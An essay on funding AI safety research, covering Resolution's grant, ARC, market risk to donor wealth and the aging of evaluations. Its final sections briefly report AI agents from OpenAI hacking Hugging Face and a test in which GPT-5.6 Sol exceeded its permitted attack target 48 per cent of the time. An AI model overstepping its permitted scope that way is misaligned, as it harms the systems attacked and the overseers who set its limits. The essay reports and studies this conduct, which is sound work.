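Access is a weaker argument, because companies sometimes give it to organisations that are funded by donations. OpenAI let Redwood analyse the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic let METR study internal data on how AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before publication, which Liam Byrne raised with Burnham at the committee hearing. An outside evaluator that depends on a company's permission may be unable to publish what it learns.

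AISI depends on companies' permission too, but they have more reasons to cooperate with it. A government can share classified information about threats, buy a company's products and pass laws that the company would rather avoid. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories to check how developers manage risks. Donors could pay for some of those experts, but only a government could force a reluctant company to let them in.

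## Resolution and the funding of long-term alignment theory

Some of AISI's senior researchers left despite its four-year budget. In June 2026 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and colleagues from its alignment team founded Resolution, a non-profit briefly called Sequent, with researchers from Timaeus, a small organisation that studies how neural networks learn. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that by 10 July Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to Resolution, about twice AISI's planned budget for the year.

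Resolution concentrates on alignment theory, and it may take years to learn whether this work is useful. Its researchers moved from government to donor funding, although people who expect donors to be impatient would place such work in government.

Money seems to have had little to do with their move. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving had described coordination as important and under-resourced. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the institute his favourite job to date and gives family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. Resolution's launch post explains why the founders did not join an AI company, but gives no reason for leaving government. The case is therefore poor evidence that public funding failed them, though it does show that people can leave posts that have long-term funding.

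### What Resolution hopes to prove

AI companies mostly train a model, look for failures and correct the ones they find. A model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly in situations that nobody could test, such as a task lasting months in the real world. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to such situations.

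Some of these reasons could come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Others could come from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough time and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to produce one for them. It plans instead to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

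Debate between AI systems, in which a judge picks the winner, shows why the founders want several kinds of theory in one organisation. A theorem might establish that honest argument wins at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy. But the theorem is useless if training never reaches that equilibrium in practice. Learning theory, the speciality of Timaeus, might show where training will end up and when to intervene. Debate might determine what behaviour to reward, which learning theory can't do.

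Resolution knows of no single approach that is likely to succeed, so it will run several under research directors, who choose their own staff and direction and report to Irving. It also counts evidence that alignment is very hard as a useful result. It is staying outside the AI companies partly because an independent group can publicise such bad news more freely, and partly because its founders think safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental.

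### The bet on automated research

The founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, before theory advancing at its normal pace would be ready, so they want AI systems to do much of the work. By June 2026, coding agents could run experiments, and frontier models had begun to settle open mathematical questions, including by disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.

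Automated research produces many ideas, and most of the difficulty is in telling real progress from apparent progress. Resolution expects combining theory and experiment to help. Suppose that AI systems propose 100 ideas, of which 5 are good, and that a mathematical check passes 90 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones. About 4.5 good ideas and 19 bad ones survive. If these then go through an experimental check that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 4 of each remain, so the share of good ideas rises from 5 per cent to roughly half.

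However, the checks may all be wrong for the same reason. If researchers start from a poor definition of safe behaviour, a correct proof and a successful experiment could both support the wrong conclusion. Choosing definitions takes judgement that mathematicians acquire over years, and Resolution wrote at its launch that AI models had less of this judgement than the best people. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

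A traditional theorist needs a salary for many years, whereas Resolution's plan requires a lot of money quickly, for computing as well as people. Resolution also wants its researchers in the same building. If separate organisations exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only about six chances to learn from one another.

### How long the grant could last

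Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The two organizations went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The announcement doesn't specify a term, so how long the grant lasts depends on how fast Resolution spends it.

Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years, and pays well above non-profit and academic norms. Suppose it employs an average of 30 people in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 after that, at $600,000 per person per year including overheads. The table shows how long the money would last at two hypothetical levels of computing spending.

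| Computing per year | Base of $108 million | Full $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |
| $30 million | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |

Even the longest of these periods is no longer than the term of a larger NSF award, so the grant is more remarkable for its size than its length. Coefficient Giving will be the only funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success, and its launch post mentions at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million. It may therefore have to show impressive results within two or three years, a pressure familiar to researchers who depend on grants.

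The conditions on the $52 million concern the organisation's size rather than its findings, which is understandable because a funder can count new employees much more easily than it can judge unfinished mathematics. But a team could still hire well and use plenty of computing while making no progress on its theory.

The case also reverses the order that Rob Reich recommends for foundations, in which a donor pays for an experiment and the state takes over what works. The alignment team built a reputation and ran a grant programme while employed by the British government, and a philanthropist then paid for its leaders to expand the work. Neither funder played the role it has in the usual account of which funder is patient.

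Resolution plans to expand by hiring people who need little mentoring. It admits that this may worsen the shortage of experienced founders for other organisations and leave fewer opportunities for beginners. A small regranting budget for outside research and shared infrastructure could offset some of these effects.

### Two older theory institutes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) funded theoretical research from donations and reserves for two decades, then largely gave up its main technical project and turned mainly to public communication. Because MIRI did not depend on any one sponsor, its researchers had time to pursue an unusual idea and the freedom to drop it. They could also continue for years without convincing many people outside the institute.

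MIRI's theory may still prove useful. MIRI did much to develop agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, and Resolution lists this field among those whose ideas might improve present-day training methods. If they do, some of the benefit of donations to MIRI will appear at an organisation that MIRI's donors never funded.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had less time and smaller grants. Open Philanthropy supported it in March 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, and made another grant of $1.25 million that November, which would have ended in late 2024. A researcher who first joined ARC as an intern in 2022 wrote on its website that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since they joined. This is ARC's own account, and faster progress is not the same as success, but a funder that judged ARC at the end of the grant would have missed the progress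 it reported in 2025.

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as executive director in 2026 and set out his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and considers ARC the most promising single backup. ARC wants to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and train it accordingly. At present, someone who wants to know how often a model will solve a certain kind of problem has to run it and count the successes.

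The plan assumes that every such regularity has an explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to 19.6 per cent. He made these guesses while recruiting for his own institute, but they are specific enough to be unusually easy to dispute.

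Christiano has committed to making the research his main focus for six months, and still spends a day a week at CAISI. He and Irving both work on questions that could take decades, but neither has limited himself to one kind of employer.

### Has ambition cost the field more than it gave?

In a tribute to people whose risky projects had not worked out, Dan Braun complained that jobs and funding discourage ambition. One commenter replied that some of those projects had done the field more harm than good. The commenter was glad that ARC had tried its approach, but thought that mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed kind, had probably been bad for AI safety. The commenter argued that able people had spent years on it when they could have done something more useful, and that its apparent ambition had made the research worse.

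Some leading researchers have lowered their hopes for interpretability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped found the field, now thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Nanda's change of mind does not show that pursuing this work was a mistake, since a sensible choice can still fail. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the same people would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe.

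The commenter also doubted that funders were biased against ambition. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger assurances of safety. That sum cannot include the Resolution grant, which fits the same description but is four times as large. Coefficient Giving has been willing to fund ambitious theory in 2026, though most of the money went to a team with famous leaders.

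Braun agreed that funders supported ambitious work, but thought it was very hard for them to assess proposals that had no short-term milestones and often came from people without a visible record. He also guessed that one independent researcher he admired could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Funders can do little about that gap except pay more, as Resolution does.

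*The Field of AI Alignment* describes how a bias toward easier problems could arise even if funders are not timid. Alice works on a hard problem, sees that she is getting nowhere and stops, or loses her funding because she has produced nothing. Bob works on an easier problem and produces something tangible every year, so his funders keep paying him even if his results have no bearing on the dangers that matter. Each decision looks reasonable, but the field fills up with people like Bob. Manso's theory of tolerance for failure suggests protecting Alice, but funders cannot use it to judge whether her problem is worth another five years.

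### Who can judge unfinished theory

In the discussion of Braun's post, another commenter guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate an ambitious proposal, and said that ideally 10 or 20 of them would do it. These people have little time, and their strong opinions about which directions are promising can count against everyone else's. The commenter had never sat in on such a funding decision, so the numbers are rough. The NSF also struggles to find reviewers for small fields.

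The founders of Resolution are among the likely candidates. While in government, AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants. When such staff leave, a public programme loses judgement that it can't easily replace, even if its budget is unchanged. At Resolution, the founders will choose regrants while competing with some of the possible recipients for staff and future donations.

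Checking a finished proof takes fewer specialists than judging whether the theorem's assumptions resemble a real AI system. A referee with no background in alignment might therefore approve a paper because its proof is correct, even though it addresses the wrong question.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) expects to produce intermediate results that a funder could look for. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They point out that cryptographers used to repair codes after each attack, and made lasting progress when they defined security precisely and designed systems to meet the definition. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety. The intermediate results would include precise definitions, and proofs that certain goals are impossible, which could be useful even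 if no complete solution appears.

An impossibility proof is especially valuable to a funder because it can justify ending a line of research without relying on anyone's research taste. The comparison with cryptography may be too favorable to alignment theory, though, because cryptographers could state what an attacker was trying to do, while alignment theorists still disagree about how to define the failure they want to prevent.

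### When a long grant protects a dead end

Reviewing theory early can save money, but a poor review may be worse than none. Suppose a funder supports ten projects that each cost 1 unit a year. One will succeed after six years and the other nine never will. The funder can pay for all ten for the full six years, or review them after two and stop those that look hopeless. The table assumes that reviewers are equally good at recognising the project that will succeed and the ones that won't.

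| Review after two years | Expected cost | Chance of keeping the good project | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Right 50% of the time | 40 | 50% | 80 |
| Right 70% of the time | 34 | 70% | 48 |
| Right 90% of the time | 27 | 90% | 30 |

Review lowers the cost of a success only if reviewers are right more than about 61 per cent of the time. A reviewer who dislikes every approach except their own could do worse than that. If the nine unsuccessful teams could recognise failure themselves after one year and stop, a success would cost only 15 units. A theorist who can say in advance what would count as failure may therefore save a funder more than an excellent reviewer could.

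Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC's idea is going to fail, the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the idea is specific and testable. A long grant to such a team is less risky than it seems, provided the researchers keep their salaries when they report failure. If admitting failure ends their jobs, they have a strong reason to ask for another year.

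Cost per success is also a less useful measure when money is plentiful and capable theorists are scarce. A funder in that position can afford nine failed projects, but the field can't get back the years its researchers spent on them. The critic of interpretability had this loss in mind. It makes stopping a failing project early more valuable, but it also makes stopping the one good project by mistake more harmful.

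Resolution could close one research division and move its people to another, which a small institute with a single idea cannot do. Irving would then have to tell a director he had recruited that the division's work was not worth continuing, while part of the organisation's grant still depended on successful hiring.

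## AI safety money that rises and falls with AI company shares

Much of the money that AI safety researchers hope to receive in the next few years belongs to people and foundations with shares in AI companies. The shareholders include Anthropic's founders and staff, the foundation that controls OpenAI, and donors who supported the field long before the AI boom. If the companies lose half their value, these shareholders will have much less to give.

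### How AI shares came to pay for AI safety

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Early employees of a successful company usually own more of it than later ones, so some of the people most likely to support safety research now have fortunes to give away.

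The company encouraged its employees to give. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that its founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares and that a programme added three dollars to every dollar early hires donated. About half of employees take part in donation matching. Nobody has promised that a particular share of this money will go to AI safety.

In October 2026 Anthropic also announced a public benefit fund that will hold 5 per cent of its shares. The fund may do little for independent safety researchers, because Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other purposes. Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one possibility. It will own the fund outright, so grantees would depend on the company's decisions as well as its share price.

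The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October. It can also appoint OpenAI's board.

Chen suspects that two older donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also have AI investments. Moskovitz's fortune came from Meta, which now spends heavily on AI. Tallinn co-founded Skype and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### A projection of $40 billion a year

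In September 2026 Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to the spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so.

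The $40 billion covers every cause, from hospitals to the arts. If 2.5 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving was on course to commit in 2026. At half a per cent, it would gain $200 million.

Funders might struggle to spend even the smaller sum well at first. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If they give away $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million on average. A second billion would double that unless funders hired more grantmakers. Some of the new money will probably have to go unspent for a while, and its value will keep changing with the market unless the donors sell their shares.

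Charities are already preparing to expand, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A charity that hires people hoping for a gift takes a bigger risk than the donor, who can give less if the shares fall.

### Anthropic's listing and the fall in AI shares

Investors were already nervous when Anthropic went public. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November 2026. This left it about 12 per cent below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

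Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 19 November. They rose 17 per cent that day, which made the company worth about $1.76 trillion. Terrats reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that they fell below $83 within a week. On 28 November, Nolan wrote that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that the shares had recovered to about 45 per cent above the offer price by 4 December.

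The table shows how these prices would affect the planned public benefit fund and a charity that had expected shares worth $10 million at the offer price.

| Time | Value of Anthropic | 5 per cent fund | The charity's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $10 million |
| End of first day | $1.76 trillion | $88 billion | $11.7 million |
| Within a week | Under $1.5 trillion | Under $75 billion | Under $10 million |
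| 4 December | About $2.2 trillion | About $109 billion | $14.5 million |

The charity could not sensibly use any one of these figures to decide how many people to hire. Anthropic's shares ended the period well above the offer price even though chip companies had a very bad autumn. A donor who owns shares in several kinds of AI company is therefore somewhat safer than one who owns only Anthropic shares.

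### How likely a crash is

Chen wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. His first question was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and, if anything, would have guessed higher than Claude's estimate of 10 per cent. Another suggested getting a proper forecast from AI systems, saying they now predict events better than people do.

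A chatbot's answer and a few reactions to it are weak evidence, but a 10 per cent chance of a crash within two years is a reasonable figure to plan with. If every two-year period carried the same risk, the chance of at least one crash in ten years would be 41 per cent. A student choosing a career should probably take that risk into account, though a team with a two-year grant might decide to ignore it.

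Smaller falls are more common and can also do harm. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost about half its market value in 2022 before rising to many times its earlier value. A charity that closed in 2022 would not have benefited from the recovery.

Early investors whose shares rise tenfold and then fall by 80 per cent still have twice what they put in. A donor in this position could keep paying for everything they supported before the boom, but perhaps not for what they promised at its peak.

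Having more donors doesn't protect a team if they all own the same kind of shares. Suppose a team has four donors, each with a 10 per cent chance of stopping their funding. If those chances are independent, the team has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four. If all four would stop only if AI shares crashed, the chance is 1 in 10.

Government funding could help, because legislatures don't set research budgets by the price of AI shares. It might offer only partial protection, though. One of Chen's commenters had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, which would also reduce tax revenue. Even then, money already appropriated would probably last some months after private donors began to cut back.

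### Whether the money comes when researchers need it

Some donors keep their AI shares on purpose. They call this mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the problem you want to solve gets worse. The shares should rise if AI advances quickly, giving the donor more to spend on making AI safe. If AI disappoints, the donor loses money but there is less to worry about. One of Chen's commenters similarly suggested that a crash might be tolerable because safety funding would be worth much less if one happened. Another thought a crash would probably mean that AI was much further from rapidly improving itself.

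But share prices depend on expected profits, and profits can disappear without AI becoming any safer. How a crash affects the need for safety research would depend on what caused the crash.

| Cause of the crash | AI progress | Need for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Models stop improving | Slows | Falls, at least for a time |
| Cheap rival models take the leading companies' customers | Continues | Stays the same or rises |
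| A recession or higher interest rates | Slows as investment falls, but existing models remain | Falls a little |
| A government closes one company and favours another | Continues elsewhere | Stays the same or rises |

The last case comes from Chen's reply to the commenter who expected a crash to delay self-improving AI. Mission hedging works well in the first case and badly in the second and fourth.

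Share prices can fall while AI progress continues, as happened on a small scale in November 2026. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters attributed the fall of 5 November to investors' worries about how companies would finance their spending on AI, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. These worries didn't mean that models had stopped improving, and METR reported rapid progress that same month.

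AI shares are likely to rise if AI becomes much more powerful, so over a decade they may well bring larger budgets in the better years often enough to meet the condition in the earlier square-root model. This is far less certain from one year to the next. A share price can also double in months, while a new research team may need a year or more to become productive, so even well-timed money can arrive too late.

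Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, sees a crash as an opportunity for campaigners. He argues that AI companies short of money would find it harder to resist restrictions, and that journalists and the public would turn against them. But politicians might instead lose interest in a technology that seemed to have failed, and people who had warned about its power might look foolish. Campaigners who want to use the opportunity would need money when it came, which is a good reason not to keep their savings in AI shares.

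### Critics who live on AI wealth

Some people who test AI companies' models or criticise the companies receive grants from donors who would profit if those companies did well. In September 2026, Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation of this arrangement. He alleged that Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, that Good Ventures supported the organisations that fund METR, and that METR therefore could not risk damaging Anthropic's growth. His figures and his account of METR's motives are allegations, not established facts.

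Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects to the whole movement's closeness to AI companies and wants other people to take the lead. Stan argues more narrowly that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, which can be true even if nobody has behaved badly.

The direct financial incentive to go easy on a company is weaker than Bass suggests. For example, an evaluator might receive $20 million a year from a foundation with all its wealth in one AI company. If the evaluator published a damaging report, the company's shares fell by 5 per cent, and the foundation cut every grant in proportion, the evaluator would lose $1 million a year. It could lose far more if people discovered that it had hidden the results, since its reputation for honesty is the main reason anyone pays for its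 work.

Fear of displeasing the donor could matter more. Shlegeris was afraid of how Open Philanthropy would judge Redwood's spending. An evaluator could be just as nervous about publishing a report that would cost its main donor hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the donor never asked it to hold back. Unconditional grants that last several years reduce this fear, as does a rule that the people who own the shares don't choose the grants.

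So far, AI wealth has not stopped people in the field from criticizing AI companies. Nolan describes more than 100 people protesting outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company over safety. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

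Loud critics are only partial evidence of independence, because they don't show what other people chose not to write or which projects never found a donor. A donor whose fortune grows when AI advances may sincerely conclude that campaigns to halt AI are a poor use of money, and could have a large effect on the field without pressuring anyone. The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it appoints the board of a company whose models its grantees might want to study.

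AI safety has few large donors who don't hold shares in AI companies. Refusing money from those who do would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also close many of the organisations that scrutinise these companies. Donors can instead sell shares and keep giving, which reduces the conflict and makes their support steadier.

### Selling shares early

A donor can protect a funding promise without selling all their shares. Suppose someone owns AI shares worth $100 million and has promised a team $10 million a year for three years. The donor could sell some shares each year to make the payments, or sell $30 million worth immediately and hold the cash. The table shows the total value of the donor's cash and remaining shares after a change in share price, before any payments and ignoring tax.

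| Change in share price | Sells nothing at first | Sells $30 million at once |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 80% | $20 million | $44 million |
| No change | $100 million | $100 million |
| Doubles | $200 million | $170 million |

After the crash, a donor who sold no shares has less than they promised. A donor who sold early can pay in full and has $14 million left, but selling early means missing out on $30 million if the shares double instead.

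The main argument against selling AI company shares now is the growth a donor would miss. If MacAskill and Davidson are right about how much investments could grow before the most important period for AI safety, a donor who sells everything now gives up most of what they could have spent then. Selling only enough to cover existing funding promises is a sensible compromise, because if the shares fall, a team that has already hired people based on a promise can't wait for them to recover.

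Companies often forbid employees to sell their shares for some months after a listing, and a founder who sells many can alarm other investors. Some donors instead give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants later. They can't take the gift back, but its value still depends on the market until the fund sells the shares.

### A reserve for two years of halved income

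Teams can also protect themselves with reserves. For example, a team of 20 people might spend $4 million a year on staff and $1 million on rented computing, and have $5 million saved, or 12 months of runway. If a crash cuts its income to $2.5 million a year for two years and income then recovers, the team can keep all its staff by drawing on its savings and halving its computing in the two bad years.

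| | Income | Spending | Reserve at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| First bad year | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Second bad year | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Recovery | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |

The team finishes the second year with $1 million left, enough for more than two months of normal spending if the next grant comes late. If it had not cut computing, it would have had nothing left.

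Without a reserve, the team would have $2.5 million to spend in each bad year. After paying for half its usual computing, it could afford 10 of its 20 people. Suppose it hires 10 new people when income recovers, and they work at 60% of normal productivity in their first year, as in the earlier example about grants. The team would then do 36 person-years of work over the three years. With the reserve it would do 60, although with less computing than usual in the first two years.

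A team that received an extra $1 million a year would need five years to save $5 million. During a boom, donors could shorten this to two years by adding 50 per cent to each annual grant. If no crash comes, the team can spend the money later. Saving delays some research, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the next two or three years will be decisive.

The reserve has to be in something safe, such as cash or short-term government debt. If the team kept it in AI shares and those shares fell by 80 per cent, only $1 million would be left, enough to cover the $2 million annual gap for six months.

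Some donors may see a team's large savings as a sign that it doesn't need their help. A donor who wants teams to save should say so in the grant agreement and agree with them on what the savings are for. Otherwise the most careful teams could lose support to those that spend everything.

### Shared reserves and endowments

Sharing a reserve saves a lot of money when teams run into trouble for separate reasons, but very little when they all depend on AI shares. Ten teams like the one above would need $50 million in total if each kept its own reserve. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of two bad years, a shared fund of $15 million could rescue three of them, and more than three would need help only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But after an AI crash all ten might need help at once, and the fund could pay for only three.

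Pooled funds are more useful for combining different kinds of donors. Researchers apply to one fund instead of several people, and the fund's staff can replace a donor who leaves. A pool also puts some distance between a critic of an AI company and the shareholder whose money funds the criticism. But it gives little security if donors can leave at any time, as they can at Lightcone Commons, so a good pool would ask them to commit for several years or give notice before leaving.

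An endowment invests a large sum and spends only a small part of it each year. If it spent 4 per cent a year, it would need $125 million to fund the $5 million team permanently. Over five years it would spend about $25 million on research and keep the rest invested. This could suit alignment theory if AI takes decades to become dangerous. A donor who expects the danger within five years would buy much more useful research by spending the $125 million directly.

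An endowment invested mostly in AI shares is not steady either. Suppose it starts with $100 million and spends 5 per cent of its current value each year. An 80 per cent crash would cut its annual grants from $5 million to $1 million. Many endowments soften these falls by basing their spending on their average value over several years. With a three-year average, and ignoring new returns and withdrawals, grants would fall to about $3.7 million, then $2.3 million, then $1 million. Averaging delays the full cut by two years, which gives teams time to find other money. Despite its size, the OpenAI Foundation has the same weakness as long as nearly all its wealth is in one company.

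### Promising several years of support

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have shown that donors can promise money years ahead even when markets are unsettled. On 30 November 2026, less than four weeks after the sharp fall in AI shares, Reid announced an additional $3.5 billion, bringing their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028.

| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
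|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's core recommendations | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | No sum announced |
| Expanded work on malaria | None announced | Part of $2 billion | The rest of the $2 billion |

The promise covers several years, but the yearly amounts differ. If the malaria money were split evenly, the total would rise from $1 billion in 2026 to $2.5 billion in 2027 and return to $1 billion in 2028, unless Coefficient Giving promised more in the meantime. At least GiveWell knows this long before it has to sign contracts with the charities it recommends.

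Reid gives two reasons for the promise. First, Coefficient Giving's models suggest that funders in global health do the most good when they spread money evenly over time, so that the best projects get funded every year. Coefficient Giving expects much more money to arrive later, so spreading the total evenly means spending more now. Second, grantees need time to plan, hire staff and expand into new places before they can use much larger sums.

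Both reasons apply to AI safety, especially the second, since the field depends on a small number of experienced people. The first is weaker because a particular AI experiment may be pointless by 2028, whereas a mosquito net will protect a child then much as it does now. Coefficient Giving could avoid this problem by promising money to teams and letting them change their research questions. Its malaria grants are similar in that it will give the money to GiveWell and let GiveWell choose the projects.

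Coefficient Giving has made smaller multi-year promises in AI safety, such as its three-year grant to Epoch AI. It could also announce a minimum total for the whole field three years ahead and decide later how to divide most of it. Teams would still have to compete, but they would know that a fall in AI shares was unlikely to stop all new grants at once, as a fall in Meta's shares helped to do in 2022. Good Ventures could make the promise credible by selling enough shares beforehand to cover the minimum.

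## Which research agendas each kind of funding serves better

A donor who promises the field a minimum total still has to decide which teams get long commitments and which get short ones. Five questions about a research agenda help with that choice:

- How long does a result stay useful? If it soon goes out of date, the team needs the freedom to change its question.
- How long does a good team take to build? The longer it takes, the more a funding gap costs.
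- How much computing or equipment does the work need? Rented computing suits a changing budget better than a laboratory's own machines do.
- Does the work need legal authority or access to unreleased models? Only governments have the first, and companies control the second, though they have more reasons to cooperate with a government body such as AISI.
- Can outsiders judge progress early? If they can, a funder can pay in stages at little risk to good projects. If they can't, it has to trust somebody's judgement for longer.

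### Capability and danger evaluations

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test for AI models, shows how quickly an evaluation can become obsolete. On 11 July 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier of 50 problems, written mostly by professors and postdocs. Each author spent weeks on research and condensed it into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch AI thought that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent at the launch and 97.6 per cent in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

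The table shows the steps in between. The first score comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), the next two from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some problem counts are calculated from the percentages, and all exclude two problems that Epoch AI made public.

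| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | Original | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 34 of 41 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Revised | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

The two versions are not strictly comparable, because a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, o4-mini would have solved only about 10 per cent of the rest, so the errors explain little of the rise. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 original problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, which suggests that OpenAI's access did not inflate that score.

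A three-year grant that paid only for Tier 4 would have had 22 months left when the test became too easy. The people who built the test were as useful as before. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a replacement made of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof that passes the proof checker Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them, and four other models solved none.

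Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated in the same way. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it. OpenAI worried that these flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The recent flaws may have been harder to exploit, but either way the old test could no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

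The way testers run a test can matter as much as the questions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same unfamiliar puzzles. The model scored 62.7 per cent with software that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A new team could easily publish the lower score without realising that a higher one was possible.

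Evaluation therefore needs teams with secure funding that are free to throw away their own tests. It also needs more access to models than ordinary users get. For example, the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September won't write trial attacks on software flaws, so an outsider with an ordinary account can't measure how well it can do this. Donors such as Coefficient Giving now pay for much of the independent work, governments pay for their own institutes, and companies sometimes fund tests of their own products, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Governments are best placed to fund tests for dangerous capabilities because they have the strongest claim to see a model before its release. Donors can fund public tests just as well as governments can.

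### Experiments on misbehaviour in current models

A measurement of how one model misbehaves can go out of date with the next release. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a rate of zero for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was testing its own model, but if the figure is right, anyone who had spent a year explaining the 48 per cent rate would have been studying the previous model's problem. The test could still be useful for the next model.

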